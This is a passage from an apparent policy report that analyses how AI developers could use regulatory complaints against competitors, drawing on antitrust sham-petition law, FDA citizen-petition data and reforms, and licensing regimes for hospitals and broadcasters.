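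4. Birch must still prove an antitrust violation. If it accuses Larch of attempted monopolization, it has to show a dangerous probability that Larch would gain monopoly power. With several other strong developers in the market, it would probably fail.

The legal definition of a sham is therefore much narrower than weaponization. On the original facts, antitrust law would protect Larch even though it admitted weaponizing the rule.

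### Many filings against one competitor

The studios filed one lawsuit, whereas the Californian truckers faced a long series of filings. Federal appeals courts disagree about whether the 1993 test applies to such a series.

In *USS-POSCO* (1994), a steel company and its non-union contractor accused several unions of overwhelming them with lawsuits and administrative complaints. The Ninth Circuit held that the test for such a series is whether the unions had a policy of filing without regard to merit in order to injure the companies. It found for the unions because they had won 15 of the 29 cases, which is hard to reconcile with indiscriminate filing. The Fourth Circuit used the same approach in *Waugh Chapel* (2013), a labour-law case in which a union had opposed a shopping centre in 14 proceedings. Only one of those proceedings had much success, so the court let the developers' claim go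 ahead.

The Third Circuit's *Hanover 3201 Realty, LLC v. Village Supermarkets, Inc* (2015) shows how a competitor can exploit a deadline. Hanover Realty had agreed to develop a site in New Jersey for a Wegmans supermarket. The site was about two miles from a ShopRite owned by Village Supermarkets, according to Day Pitney's *When Land Use and Antitrust Collide* (2015). Hanover had two years to get its permits before Wegmans could pull out, according to LexPlug's *Hanover 3201 Realty, LLC v. Village Supermarkets, Inc*. Village and its subsidiary challenged the permits before agencies and in court. One set of objections forced Hanover to survey the site for a species of bat, according to Courthouse News.

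The Third Circuit ruled 2–1 that Hanover could sue. Village could succeed without winning any of its challenges, by making the permits too expensive or delaying them until Wegmans left. The court held that a series of filings can be a sham if a company makes them as a policy, without regard to their merits, to hurt a competitor. It was ruling on Hanover's allegations and did not find that Village had done this. The Supreme Court declined to review the decision in *Village Supermarkets, Inc. v. Hanover 3201 Realty, LLC* (2016). In 2017, a New Jersey appeals court adopted the Third Circuit's reasoning for state claims in another supermarket dispute, as Day Pitney reported.

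The First Circuit reached the opposite result in *Puerto Rico Telephone Company, Inc. v. San Juan Cable LLC* (2017). The telephone company had asked Puerto Rico's telecommunications regulator for permission to offer television over the internet. San Juan Cable, a cable television company trading as OneLink, fought the application before the regulator, other officials, and local and federal courts. The telephone company eventually got its licence and sued. It counted 24 petitions, all unsuccessful, while the trial court counted 13, of which OneLink had won four. The counts differ partly over whether each motion in a case is a separate petition, a choice that can substantially change a company's success rate.

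The First Circuit accepted the telephone company's count and still ruled for OneLink. The trial court had found all the petitions objectively reasonable, and the telephone company had failed to challenge that finding properly on appeal. The judges doubted that reasonable petitions lose their protection just because there are many. One large lawsuit can burden a competitor more than several small ones. They also thought that a company that files 24 petitions, none of them frivolous, probably chose its arguments with some care. OneLink also stood to benefit from winning, because a victory would have lawfully kept its competitor out.

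OneLink's 24 straight losses make the point about care less convincing. If each petition had an independent 20% chance of success, OneLink would have lost all of them only about 0.5% of the time, or 8% of the time if each had a 10% chance. The petitions were not really independent, since they raised related issues, but the losses still suggest that "reasonable" petitions can have little chance of success. The First Circuit more or less conceded this when it said that winning was clearly not OneLink's main concern.

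The decision is also narrower than it looks. Judge David Barron argued in a concurring opinion that the court had not ruled out liability for a series of reasonable petitions, and a second member of the three-judge panel joined him, giving the opinion majority support. A company may petition in order to win, but Barron doubted that it may use petitions to make a newcomer's own licence application so expensive that the newcomer gives up, since the newcomer has a right to petition too. He still voted for OneLink because the telephone company had no clear and convincing evidence of such a plan. OneLink had made no public threat like the one the established trucking companies allegedly made. The telephone company pointed out that OneLink dropped its challenge once the licence was granted and might have paid for half of another company's lawsuit, but Barron thought this was not enough.

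The Supreme Court declined to hear the case in 2018, although antitrust scholars had urged it to (Elhauge and Lipsky, 2018, *Brief of Antitrust Scholars as Amici Curiae in Support of Petitioner*). By 2021, more than half of the circuits had taken a position on the question (American Bar Association, 2021). The disagreement may matter for AI companies because the three states with frontier AI laws are in different circuits. A company that filed a string of weak but arguable complaints would face the broader *USS-POSCO* test in California. New York is in the Second Circuit, which the First Circuit lists among the courts that take a similar view. Illinois is in the Seventh Circuit, which ruled for the petitioning side in 2020. Even the broader test has had limited effect. The First Circuit noted in 2017 that no court using it had upheld liability in a case without any frivolous petitions.

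### Lies told to agencies

Antitrust law protects false statements more in politics than in court. The trial judge in *Noerr* found that the railroads had distorted fragments of truth into falsehood, and the Supreme Court held that this did not violate the Sherman Act. But in *California Motor Transport* the Court said that misrepresentations are not immune in "the adjudicatory process", in which an official or judge decides a particular case on the evidence. It gave the example of a company that gets a patent by fraud and then uses it to exclude a competitor.

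In 1993 the Supreme Court left open how far a litigant's fraud can lead to antitrust liability, so the lower courts have had to decide. A brief from the U.S. Department of Justice describes *Armstrong Surgical Center v. Armstrong County Memorial Hospital* (1999), in which a company accused its competitors of misleading a state agency, which then refused the company the certificate it needed to enter the market. The Third Circuit held that the competitors were immune, partly because the agency had investigated the matter itself.

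This distinction is awkward for AI safety because the fastest channels for warning officials are the least formal. Amazon's warning about Fable 5 went through such a channel, though there is no sign that any of it was false. A company that lied to officials in a private conversation could argue that it was engaged in politics, where the immunity covers lies. The same lie in a sworn statement at a licensing hearing would be much easier to attack. Knowingly making a materially false statement to a federal agency can also be a crime, but prosecutors, not the injured competitor, decide whether to bring charges.

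### The European approach

EU law prohibits companies with a dominant market position from abusing it. The rule doesn't apply to smaller companies acting alone, so a developer with many strong competitors could probably file abusive complaints without breaking it.

For lawsuits, the European test is about as strict as the American one. ITT Promedia, a publisher of telephone directories in Belgium, complained to the European Commission that the national telephone company, Belgacom, was using lawsuits to harass it. The Commission rejected the complaint. It said that a lawsuit is abusive only if it meets two conditions. It cannot reasonably be seen as an attempt to assert the suing company's rights, and so serves only to harass, and it is part of a plan to eliminate competition. In *ITT Promedia v Commission* (1998), the EU's Court of First Instance upheld the rejection because access to the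 courts is a fundamental right, so suing can be an abuse only in wholly exceptional circumstances.

European courts have been stricter than American ones about misleading statements to agencies. AstraZeneca gave several national patent offices misleading information about when its ulcer drug Losec had first received marketing approval, which helped it obtain longer protection against generic competitors. It also withdrew its approvals for Losec capsules in some countries, which made it harder for generic versions to get approval. The EU's Court of Justice upheld the finding of abuse and a fine of €52.5 million in 2012. AstraZeneca argued that its reading of the law had been reasonable, a defense that can protect a petition in the United States, but the court answered that a company relying on such a reading should have told the patent offices which dates it was using and why.

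In October 2024 the Commission fined Teva €462.6 million over its multiple sclerosis drug Copaxone. It found that Teva had filed overlapping patents and withdrawn them when they were about to be struck down, which forced competitors to start their challenges again. It also found that Teva had spread misleading doubts about the safety of a competing drug that health authorities had approved. This closely parallels an AI company casting doubt on a competitor's model after a regulator has cleared it. Teva challenged the decision before the EU's General Court in 2025.

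### Whether the American test protects too much

The case against the American test has four premises:

1. A filing can do most of its harm while it is pending, whatever the final decision.
2. One arguable point is enough to make a filing immune, even with written proof of a bad motive.
3. The competitor cannot rely on the fact that the filing failed, because losing is not proof of abuse.
4. If the competitor does manage to prove abuse, it will do so years later.

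Critics conclude that the test neither deters abusive filings nor repairs the damage they do.

The premise about arguable points is especially strong for AI. The studios' suit was reasonable largely because the law was unsettled, as nearly all frontier AI law is now. SB 53 has been in force for less than a year, and developers write their own frameworks in broad language, so a competent lawyer could find an arguable violation of most of them. A complaint would be baseless mainly if its facts were plainly wrong.

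Proving abuse can also take years. Jones Day's *Cable company wins favorable U.S. Supreme Court ruling* (2018) recounts that the telephone company in Puerto Rico applied for its licence in 2008 and sued in 2011, and that the case ended in 2018. If an AI model lasts six months, those seven years of litigation would span 14 generations. Puerto Rico Telephone Company (2018) claimed that OneLink's petitions had preserved a monopoly for four years and cost consumers tens or hundreds of millions of dollars. If obstacles like this delay cut the chance of a penalty from 5% to 1% in the invented 18-day example, the penalty needed to deter the filing rises from $138 million to $690 million.

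The courts' refusal to treat a loss as proof of abuse is easier to defend. Someone loses every lawsuit, and many complaints that look sound at first turn out to be mistaken. If failure counted as abuse, an engineer who honestly misread a test would be liable along with a company that made up a test.

Defenders of the test rely on the US First Amendment right to petition. *Noerr-Pennington* (2014) describes the sham exception as deliberately narrow to protect that right. Klein argued that if courts looked at motive first, the risk of a countersuit would deter some true warnings. Triple damages make that risk large. Suppose a true warning leads to an 18-day suspension that costs the competitor $180 million. Tripled damages would be $540 million, so even a 5% chance that a jury will misjudge the filer's motive creates an expected liability of $27 million. Few companies would accept that liability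 to report a danger that mainly threatens other people.

This is a good reason not to make antitrust liability much easier to prove for a single filing. It is a weaker reason for a long series of filings, because a company's pattern of conduct provides evidence that one complaint cannot. Barron's requirement of clear and convincing evidence would protect most honest companies that file repeatedly, while still leaving companies liable if they planned to exhaust a competitor.

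The right to petition lets a company ask an official to act, but it doesn't oblige the official to suspend a competitor's model while considering the request.

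## What drug approval shows about petitions filed to delay a competitor

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has received competitors' objections to new medicines for decades, and since 2007 a statute has barred it from delaying a medicine merely because someone objected. Anyone may file a *citizen petition*, a formal request that the FDA take or refrain from an action, such as approving a drug. The FDA set up the procedure in the 1970s so that ordinary people could raise concerns about food and drugs. Most petitions about drugs now come from brand-name drug companies, and many of these are about cheaper copies. The FDA publishes the petitions and its answers, so researchers can count them, which nobody can yet do for complaints about AI models.

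### How a petition can hold up a generic drug

A generic drug is a copy of a brand-name drug with the same active ingredient. Since 1984, its maker has not had to repeat the brand company's clinical trials. It only has to show that the copy is *bioequivalent*, meaning roughly that the body absorbs it the same way. Carrier and Wander (2012), in *Citizen Petitions*, report that the first generic usually costs 5 to 25% less than the brand, and that the price falls to about a quarter of the brand's once six or more generics are on sale. The brand company loses 45 to 90% of its market share within a year.

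A petition can postpone that loss as follows:

1. A generic company applies for approval, often while the brand company's patent is still in force. The FDA takes about four years on average to approve a generic.
2. Near the end of the review, the brand company petitions the FDA to require another study or a stricter test of the generic.
3. FDA scientists and lawyers check the petition, even if they have already considered the same issue.
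4. If the FDA won't approve the generic until it has answered the petition, the generic stays off the market.
5. The FDA denies the petition and approves the generic, sometimes on the same day. The brand company keeps what it earned in the meantime.

The delay depends on when the company files its petition. Suppose the FDA takes 150 days to answer and waits until then to approve the generic. A petition filed at least 150 days before the generic could otherwise have gone on sale causes no delay, because the FDA can deal with it while the rest of the review continues. A later petition delays the generic by the part of the 150 days that falls after that date, which can be almost five months if the company files the day before the patent expires.

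Suppose, with invented figures, that a brand drug brings in $2 million a day and would lose 60% of that once generics arrive. A last-minute petition that delayed generics by 150 days would protect $1.2 million a day, or $180 million in total. If the petition costs $500,000 to prepare, a 0.3% chance of causing that delay is enough to cover the cost on average.

### Counting the petitions

Carrier and Wander examined every petition about human drugs that they could find in a government database for 2001 to 2010, except some routine requests by generic companies. They read each petition and the FDA's answer. When the FDA granted only some of a petition's requests, they judged whether the answer was essentially a grant or a denial. By this count, the FDA denied 81% of the petitions. Brand companies filed 68% of the petitions, and more than three-quarters of theirs were about generics.

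In *Citizen Petitions*, Carrier and Minniti (2016) studied every petition filed from 2011 to 2015 under section 505(q), which Congress added to the drug statute in 2007. These petitions ask the FDA to act on a pending application for a generic or another product that relies on an earlier drug's approval. Brand companies filed 92% of them, and the FDA also denied 92%. Companies filed 39% of the petitions within six months of the expiration of a patent or *FDA exclusivity* (a period when the agency may not approve competing products). The FDA denied 98% of these late petitions, according to Carrier (2018) in *Five Actions to Stop Citizen Petition Abuse*. In one case, Bayer filed a day before its patent on the contraceptive device Mirena expired.

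The FDA's own figures look less one-sided. Its *Sixteenth Annual Report on Delays in Approvals of Applications* covers all 265 section 505(q) petitions resolved between the 2008 and 2023 fiscal years, which run from October to September. The FDA counts mixed answers separately.

| Petitions counted | Denied | Granted | Mixed or withdrawn |
|---|---|---|---|
| Carrier and Wander: human drugs, filed 2001–2010 | 81% | 19% | sorted into the other columns |
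| Carrier and Minniti: section 505(q), filed 2011–2015 | 92% | 8% | none listed |
| FDA: section 505(q), resolved 2008–2023 | 71% | 4% | 25% |

How mixed answers are counted probably explains much of the difference. In fiscal years 2011 to 2015, the FDA fully denied 72 of 105 petitions, or 69%, and gave mixed answers to another 26. If those count as denials too, the rate rises to 93%, close to Carrier and Minniti's figure.

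To study when companies file petitions, Feldman, Frondorf and colleagues (2017), in *Empirical Evidence of Drug Pricing Games*, collected 249 petitions from 2000 to 2012 that could have delayed a generic and matched them where possible with the generic's application. According to the summary by Feldman, Gray and Ashkenazi in *Empirical Evidence of Drug Companies Using Citizen Petitions to Hold Off Competition*, companies filed 33 of the 158 petitions with a known approval date, or 21%, in the six months before the FDA approved the generic. If companies had spread their petitions evenly over a four-year review, only 12.5% would have fallen in those six months.

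These figures count back from the generic's approval, whereas Carrier and Minniti's measure time from a patent or exclusivity date. The approval date can depend on the petition. If the FDA answers a petition after five months and approves the generic the same day, the petition will have been filed five months before approval, whatever the company intended.

### What a denial rate cannot prove

A high denial rate is, by itself, only weak evidence that companies file petitions to delay competitors. Carrier and Wander found that the FDA denied every petition that universities, doctors and hospitals filed between 2001 and 2010. These petitioners usually have no monopoly to protect, so delay was probably not their motive.

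The FDA can also deny a petition without deciding whether its claims are true. In August 2021, a law firm asked the agency to halt two trials of an Alzheimer's drug made by Cassava Sciences, alleging serious problems with the company's data. AgencyIQ's *Want an investigation into data irregularities?* explains that the FDA denied the petition because it was the wrong procedure for requesting an investigation. The scientists behind the petition had bet against Cassava's shares, so they stood to profit if others believed them. In 2024, Cassava paid $40 million to settle federal charges that it had misled investors about the results of an earlier trial.

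Even when the FDA denies a petition on the merits, it can miss a real problem. One of Carrier and Wander's main examples of harm is a petition by Biovail that delayed a generic version of the antidepressant Wellbutrin XL for 133 days and cost consumers an estimated $600 million. Biovail had asked for more tests of equivalence. In 2012, years after generics had entered the market, the FDA found that one of them, the 300 mg version of Budeprion XL, was not equivalent to the brand, and its makers withdrew it. The tests Biovail wanted might not have caught the problem, but the FDA's confidence in 2006 was partly misplaced.

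Grants are unreliable evidence too. Gary Buehler, who ran the FDA's generic drugs office, told a Senate committee in 2006 that the agency often granted requests for things it was already doing or planning. For example, the maker of the bladder drug Ditropan XL asked for tests on patients who had eaten and patients who had not. The FDA granted that part of the petition after more than 14 months, although its guidelines already called for both. The petition counted as a partial success, but its only possible effect was to delay the generic's approval.

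A company may have hoped to win even if such petitions rarely succeed, because a small chance of keeping a generic off the market for another year can be worth more than a petition costs.

Late filing is better evidence of motive than the denial of a petition, provided the company could have filed earlier. Mylan petitioned in January 2015 against Teva's generic version of the EpiPen, an emergency injector for allergic reactions. Carrier points out that Teva had applied for approval in 2008 and gave detailed descriptions of its product in a lawsuit in 2010. Mylan was working closely with the company that sued, so it had probably known the relevant facts for more than four years. However, the FDA didn't approve Teva's injector until 2018, and the petition alone can't explain a delay that long.

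### The 2007 remedy

Congress added section 505(q) after hearings on the backlog of petitions. Before that, the FDA aimed to respond within 180 days, but it could send a tentative reply and postpone the decision. The FDA took 2,644 days to resolve a petition that Aventis filed in 2003 about the blood thinner Lovenox.

The law has four main parts:

- **No delay by default.** The FDA may not delay an approval because of a request from outside unless the request is a formal written petition and the agency finds a delay "necessary to protect the public health". It must consider the petition separately from the application, and tell the applicant within 30 days if it decides that a delay is necessary.
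- **A deadline.** The FDA originally had 180 days to make a final decision. Congress shortened this to 150 days in 2012, and nobody can extend it, even with the petitioner's consent.
- **Certification.** The petitioner must certify that the petition includes all the information it relies on, as well as representative unfavourable information that it knows about. It must state when it first learned of the facts, and name anyone paying for the petition, which makes it harder to use a front complainant.
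- **Summary denial.** The FDA may reject a petition without a full review if its primary purpose is delay and it does not "on its face raise valid scientific or regulatory issues".

The law did not reduce the number of petitions at first. Carrier and Wander found that yearly filings rose from 27 to 34 after it passed, and that brand companies' petitions against generics rose from about 9 to 16. Feldman and colleagues also found that companies filed petitions closer to the date of the generic's approval. The share filed within 18 months of approval rose from 41% before the law to 56% afterwards.

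Petitions came closer to generic approval after 2007, which could mean that companies filed later or that the deadline made the FDA answer faster. Suppose a company always files a year before the generic would otherwise be approved. If the FDA takes three years to answer and holds up the generic until then, the petition comes three years before approval. If the FDA answers within the 180-day deadline, the petition comes one year before approval. The company has filed at the same point in both cases, but the deadline has removed two years of delay. Feldman and colleagues acknowledge that long reviews before 2007 could have pushed approvals back in this way.

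The deadline also requires the FDA to put section 505(q) petitions ahead of its other work, including petitions that raise safety concerns about drugs already in use. The agency told Congress that it met its deadlines partly by moving staff away from other petitions. A company that files weak objections to a competitor's drug can therefore slow the FDA's response to a doctor's warning about a different drug.

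### Why the FDA left summary denial unused

Gaffney (2014), in *FDA Cracking Down on Attempts to Delay Entry of Generic Drugs*, reported that the FDA had never used its power of summary denial in the seven years since Congress granted it. Carrier recounts that the FDA called the standard "extremely difficult to meet". Officials must show both that the company's primary purpose was delay and that the petition raises no valid issue on its face. A petition rarely contains evidence of its author's motives, and a competent scientist can nearly always make an objection look plausible on first reading. An official who wrongly dismisses a petition may also be blamed years later for an unsafe drug, while an unnecessary review attracts little attention.

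Carrier suggested replacing both conditions with a time limit, which is easier for officials to check than a company's motive. The company would have to file within a year of learning about a problem, unless the FDA granted a waiver.

The FDA instead changed its practice through the guidance *Citizen Petitions and Petitions for Stay of Action Subject to Section 505(q)* (2019). The guidance lists factors the agency will consider when judging whether a company filed a petition mainly to delay a competitor. The FDA also said it would name such petitions in its reports to Congress and refer them to the FTC, which enforces competition law.

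The FDA (2019) also tied its 150-day deadline for answering petitions to the date by which it aims to finish reviewing the generic, so a petition against an application with a distant target date would no longer get priority. Pink Sheet's *US FDA Changing View of Citizen Petition Response Time* predicted that, as a result, fewer petitions would need an answer within 150 days.

The number of section 505(q) petitions fell. The FDA resolved 21 in fiscal year 2018 but only three in 2021. It received five new ones in 2021, according to its *Fourteenth Annual Report on Delays in Approvals of Applications*, then seven in 2022 and four in 2023. The agency thinks its guidance may have contributed to the decline. Because the guidance also changed which petitions fall under the section, the decline doesn't show how much companies were deterred.

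In December 2021, the FDA finally accused a company of filing a petition to delay a competitor. Par Sterile Products sold Vasostrict, an injection that raises dangerously low blood pressure. The drug's 2020 sales were more than $780 million, or about $2.1 million a day, according to Endpoints News' *FDA seeks FTC action after rejecting petition to block first generics*. Par had sued Eagle Pharmaceuticals over a planned generic and lost. On November 8, 2021, Par petitioned the FDA not to approve Eagle's version without proof that its acidity would stay within limits during storage.

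The FDA denied the petition 37 days later and approved Eagle's drug the same day. It wrote that Par appeared to have filed mainly to cause delay and had raised no valid issue, according to Pink Sheet's *FDA Slams Citizen Petition*. The agency said Par had provided no evidence that the acidity would drift and had not addressed the trial court's findings against that theory. This was apparently the first time the FDA had cited intent to delay as a ground for denying a petition. The FDA's *Fifteenth Annual Report on Delays in Approvals of Applications* confirms that the agency referred the matter to the FTC.

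Par denied any intention to delay. Its lawyer said that the court had not seen data on the batches that mattered most, and that the petition had openly cited the court's decision. He added that Par had first raised the issue in a private letter in September, which the FDA could have ignored when approving the generic. This last point is reasonable, since a company that wanted only delay would have had less reason to begin with a letter. The FDA's case was unusually easy because a judge had already heard evidence on the disputed facts. A regulator that receives a new claim about an AI model will seldom have a trial record to check it against.

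### How many approvals petitions delayed

The FDA counted only nine petitions that delayed approvals between fiscal years 2008 and 2015. They held up ten products, seven of which were generics approved in the first six years. Gaffney's figures show 2,806 generic approvals in those six years, so petitions delayed about one in 400. According to the FDA's *Annual CDER Reports to Congress*, the agency reported one more delay, of 28 days, in 2016, and later corrected its 2017 report to say that there had been none that year. It also found none in 2021, 2022 or 2023. Ned Sharpless, then the agency's acting head, said in 2019 that petitions had rarely delayed specific approvals but did burden the review process, according to the Center for Biosimilars.

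Carrier argues that this count is too low because the FDA does not regard a petition as causing delay if the agency answers it within the deadline. A generic could be ready for approval in January, wait until May for the FDA to answer a petition, and not be counted as delayed. Carrier and Minniti found several cases in which the FDA denied a petition and approved the generic on the same day, which may mean that the generic had been waiting for that decision.

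But the FDA may equally have held its answer to the petition until the generic was ready. The brand company can challenge a denial in court because it is a final decision, so if the agency announces it early, it may face a lawsuit before the generic is ready. If it announces both decisions together, the generic can go on sale before a judge intervenes. Carrier recognizes this possibility and proposes that the FDA publish the date on which it would have approved the generic without the petition. Without that date, a same-day decision doesn't show whether the petition delayed the generic by months or not at all.

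Feldman (2020), in *The Burden on Society from Eleventh-Hour "Citizen Petitions"*, tried to isolate the petitions that had clearly caused delay. She looked for cases where the FDA denied a late petition within one business day of approving the generic, and the generic then went on sale within a week. She found four petitions with adequate price data, about drugs for high blood pressure, depression and muscle spasms. She estimated that they delayed generics for a total of 521 days and cost the public $1.9 billion, or $3.6 million a day.

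Feldman calls this estimate conservative because it leaves out every petition that was only one obstacle among several. But it is probably too high for the four petitions she included. She assumes that each generic would have won approval on the day the brand company filed its petition. She also estimates national use of the drugs from a sample of just under one million Medicare patients, who are mostly over 65 and probably take more blood pressure medicine than other Americans.

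The largest and most doubtful part of the estimate comes from the antidepressant use of Seroquel. Feldman attributes 200 days of delay to AstraZeneca's petition. But by her dates, the FDA denied the petition on March 7, 2012, 20 days before approving the generic, so it doesn't meet her one-day criterion. AstraZeneca's exclusive rights to the drug lasted until March 26, and the FDA approved generics the next day, so the exclusivity explains the wait better than the petition does. Excluding Seroquel leaves three petitions and 321 days of delay.

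Feldman and the FDA count delay differently, as her remaining 2012 case shows. Acorda petitioned against a generic version of the muscle relaxant Zanaflex in September 2011. The FDA denied the petition 149 days later and approved the generic the same day. Feldman counts 149 days of delay, but the FDA reported no delays that fiscal year because it had answered within the 180 days then allowed. The true delay could be anywhere from zero to 149 days. Petitions probably delay few approvals, but a single delay to a popular drug can cost hundreds of millions of dollars.

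### FTC v. Shire ViroPharma

The FTC first sued a company over citizen petitions in February 2017. The company, ViroPharma, sold Vancocin capsules, which treat a life-threatening gut infection. The drug acts in the gut and little of it enters the bloodstream, so a generic company cannot easily prove equivalence with blood tests. In 2006 the FDA began to accept laboratory tests of how the capsules dissolve, and ViroPharma objected that these were inadequate.

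Over the next six years, ViroPharma made 46 filings, including three lawsuits against the FDA and 24 filings related to citizen petitions. The FTC alleged that no company had ever made so many filings to the FDA about one drug, that the filings lacked supporting clinical data, and that they had delayed generics at a cost of hundreds of millions of dollars. The FDA rejected ViroPharma's arguments and approved generic versions in April 2012.

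The FTC lost because it went directly to federal court too late. The statute it relied on allows that only when a company "is violating, or is about to violate" the law. When the FTC sued in 2017, the petitions had been over for almost five years. Shire had bought ViroPharma in 2014 and then sold Vancocin to another company. A district court dismissed the case in 2018, and the Third Circuit affirmed the dismissal in February 2019.

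The FTC argued that it needed to show only a past violation and a reasonable likelihood that the company would do something similar again. It said Shire was still a drug company with the same opportunities and incentives. The Third Circuit held that "about to violate" means something more immediate. The FTC could still have brought a case before its own administrative judges, but it could not use the faster route through federal court for conduct that had ended long ago.

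The court never decided whether ViroPharma's petitions were a sham, so the case does not establish whether 46 filings are too many. But it shows that a penalty can fail for reasons unrelated to the merits, because the FTC usually needs to investigate before it sues, and by then the filings may have stopped. The Supreme Court made this provision still less useful in 2021, when it held in another case that the FTC cannot use it to recover money for past violations.

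The Stop STALLING Act, first introduced in Congress in 2019, would close part of this gap. It would let the FTC seek civil penalties for sham petitions about pending drug applications, including a series of petitions that a company files so that the process itself hinders a competitor. The maximum penalty could equal all the revenue the company earned from the drug while the FDA reviewed the petition. The Senate Judiciary Committee approved a version of the bill in April 2025.

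Unlike a fixed fine, a penalty tied to revenue grows with the length of the review. In the invented example, the drug would earn $300 million during a 150-day review. If the petition had a 20% chance of protecting $180 million in sales, its expected gain would be $36 million, or $35.5 million after the cost of filing. A penalty equal to the drug's revenue during the review would make the petition unprofitable if the company had at least a 12% chance of being caught. In fiscal years 2021 to 2023, the FDA judged that one of 16 petitions was filed mainly for delay, though nobody knows how many of the others were.

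The likely savings are also uncertain. The Congressional Budget Office estimated in 2019 that the bill would save the government $117 million over ten years. Feldman estimated that just four petitions cost government insurance programmes $782 million. Her figure covers delays that had already happened, whereas the budget office had to predict how many petitions the bill would stop, but the gap is still very wide.

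### From generic drugs to AI models

Several features of the drug cases would apply to AI. A petition is cheap compared with the sales it might protect, and it does the most harm when nothing else is keeping the product off the market. Officials who fear blame for an unsafe product have a reason to wait before allowing it. A strict deadline for answering competitors' complaints can also delay the review of other people's warnings, which would be a serious problem for a new AI agency with few technical staff.

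The time limits would not transfer well to AI. If a frontier model has a commercial life of six months, a 150-day review would use up more than 80% of it.

The FDA also publishes the patents on each brand-name drug, so a company can time its petition around their expiration, and a researcher can later identify petitions that came suspiciously late. A frontier AI developer, by contrast, may announce a model on the day it goes on sale. Outsiders often cannot test the model before then, so even honest warnings will tend to arrive at the most damaging moment. Amazon's warning about Fable 5 came about as early as an outsider without advance access could have given it.

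Brand companies also gain more from delay than most AI developers would. The only seller of a drug keeps nearly all the business that a generic would have taken, but if an AI company delayed a competitor, other developers would pick up some of the customers that competitor lost.

The most important difference between generic drugs and AI is what the regulator already knows. A generic drug has to match a product that patients have used for years, and in most cases the FDA has an accepted way to measure the match. The Vancocin case shows how much longer a dispute can last when the measure itself is in question. A new frontier model has no older product to match, and there is no agreed scale for how dangerous a flaw is.

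Buehler told the Senate that petitions very rarely raised issues his colleagues had not fully considered. His colleagues already had the generic company's test results and years of experience with the original drug. California's attorney general, by contrast, has a developer's published framework, its incident reports and whatever outsiders choose to send. In the Fable 5 case, the government's testers missed a way around the safeguards, and a competitor's researchers found it. An AI regulator that treated competitors' warnings as sceptically as the FDA treats brand companies' petitions would therefore lose more information than the FDA does.

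## Licensing and approval before release

A generic drug maker cannot sell a product until the FDA approves it, so it can lose months of sales if a competitor's petition delays approval. Congress is now considering a bill that would put frontier developers in a similar position. Licensing can hurt competitors in two ways. Companies may have a right to object to a particular applicant, which delays that applicant's licence. The licence may also carry conditions that cost every company about the same amount, which is hardest on small companies. Quick decisions reduce the harm from objections but not the cost of the conditions. Exempting small companies addresses that cost, but large companies could still object to each other's applications.

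### Hospitals that oppose new hospitals

In about 35 states, a company needs a *certificate of need* before it can open or expand certain health facilities. To get one, it has to convince a state agency that the area needs the new beds, scanners or operating rooms. New York passed the first of these laws in 1964. At the time, insurers mostly reimbursed hospitals for their costs, so legislators feared that patients would pay for empty beds. Congress pushed other states to follow in 1974 and dropped the policy in 1986, but most states kept their laws.

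The agency typically announces each application, and existing hospitals can submit evidence against it. In many states, they can also ask for a hearing and appeal an approval. Even if they lose at every stage, they can delay a new competitor by months.

The legal test also helps the objector. A hospital's complaint that it will lose patients is not a valid objection under a safety law, but under a certificate-of-need law it is evidence that the area already has enough beds. In a 2016 statement on a South Carolina bill, the FTC and the Department of Justice warned that existing providers can use these laws to block or delay competitors.

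It can be hard to tell whether an objection changed the outcome of an application. In *Tiwari v. Friedlander* (2022), two men wanted to open a home health agency for Nepali-speaking patients in Louisville, Kentucky. Baptist Health, a large hospital company, opposed them, and the state refused their application. But the state might have refused anyway, because its own formula showed no need for another agency. A federal appeals court upheld the law requiring state approval.

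Economists have the same difficulty on a larger scale. *Certificate-of-Need Regulation and Entry* (Ford and Kaserman, 1993) found that fewer dialysis companies entered the market in states with certificate-of-need laws. *Input Constraints and the Efficiency of Entry* (Cutler, Huckman and Kolstad, 2010) studied heart surgery in Pennsylvania after the state's law ended in 1996. New programmes opened and more patients went to better surgeons, but the paper concluded that the overall effect on welfare was roughly neutral. *Certificate of Need Laws* (Conover and Bailey, 2020) reviewed 90 studies and found no settled answer on how the laws affect spending, health or access to care.

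Comparisons of places with and without a law, such as Ford and Kaserman's, measure the combined effect of refusals under the state's formula, delays that competitors cause, and companies that never apply because they expect a fight. Those companies don't appear in any count of denials, so a state could approve nearly every application and still deter many newcomers.

### Radio stations and the public interest

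American broadcasting law gives competitors a narrower role. In 1936 the Telegraph Herald newspaper applied to the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) to build a radio station in Dubuque, Iowa. Sanders Brothers, which ran a station across the Mississippi, objected that the town had too little advertising to support both. The FCC approved the newspaper's station anyway, and Sanders appealed.

In *FCC v. Sanders Brothers Radio Station* (1940), the Supreme Court held that harm to a competitor is not in itself a reason to refuse a broadcasting licence, because Congress had left broadcasting open to competition. But it also held that Sanders, as a competitor, could appeal the FCC's decision, because Congress might have thought that only someone facing a financial loss would care enough to bring the FCC's legal errors to a court. Sanders could therefore appeal because of its own potential loss,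 but it had to argue on the public's behalf. It lost the case more than four years after the newspaper it opposed had applied for a licence.

An AI regulator could treat developers' warnings about each other's models the same way, examining the reported flaw and disregarding lost customers.

Congress later gave objectors much more power, then took most of it back. From 1952, a competitor could protest a licence that the FCC had granted without a hearing, and the protest generally suspended the licence until the FCC held one, which was close to an automatic stay. In 1956 Congress let the FCC keep a licence in force if the public interest required it. In 1960 it replaced protests with *petitions to deny*, which competitors and others with a stake file before the FCC decides.

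A petition to deny an FCC licence has to allege specific facts, and someone with personal knowledge has to swear to them. The petitioner must send the applicant a copy. If the petition raises no substantial question of fact and the application is otherwise sound, the FCC can grant the licence without a hearing.

The FCC also forbids an applicant to pay an objector more than its legitimate expenses for withdrawing. Suppose each week of delay costs an applicant $1 million and the FCC needs ten weeks to reject a worthless petition. Without the limit, the applicant would pay up to $10 million to have the petition withdrawn, so even someone who doesn't compete with the applicant could make money by objecting.

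Competitors found a way to bring their own losses back into the argument. In *Carroll Broadcasting Co. v. FCC* (1958), an appeals court required the FCC to consider whether a new station would damage an existing one so badly that the public lost service. The FCC abandoned this doctrine in 1988. An AI developer could similarly claim that a cheap new model would force other developers to spend less on safety. The claim might be true, but considering it would turn a safety review into a dispute about competition.

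### One cost, two companies

Licensing can also exclude a company even if nobody objects to it. In a hypothetical example, a rule requires each developer to spend $20 million a year on testing, security and paperwork. Before the rule, Cedar, a large developer, and Elm, a small one, both earn a profit of 8% of revenue.

| | Cedar | Elm |
|---|---|---|
| Annual revenue | $20 billion | $200 million |
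| Profit before the rule | $1.6 billion | $16 million |
| Cost of the rule | $20 million | $20 million |
| Cost as a share of revenue | 0.1% | 10% |
| Result after the rule | $1.58 billion profit | $4 million loss |

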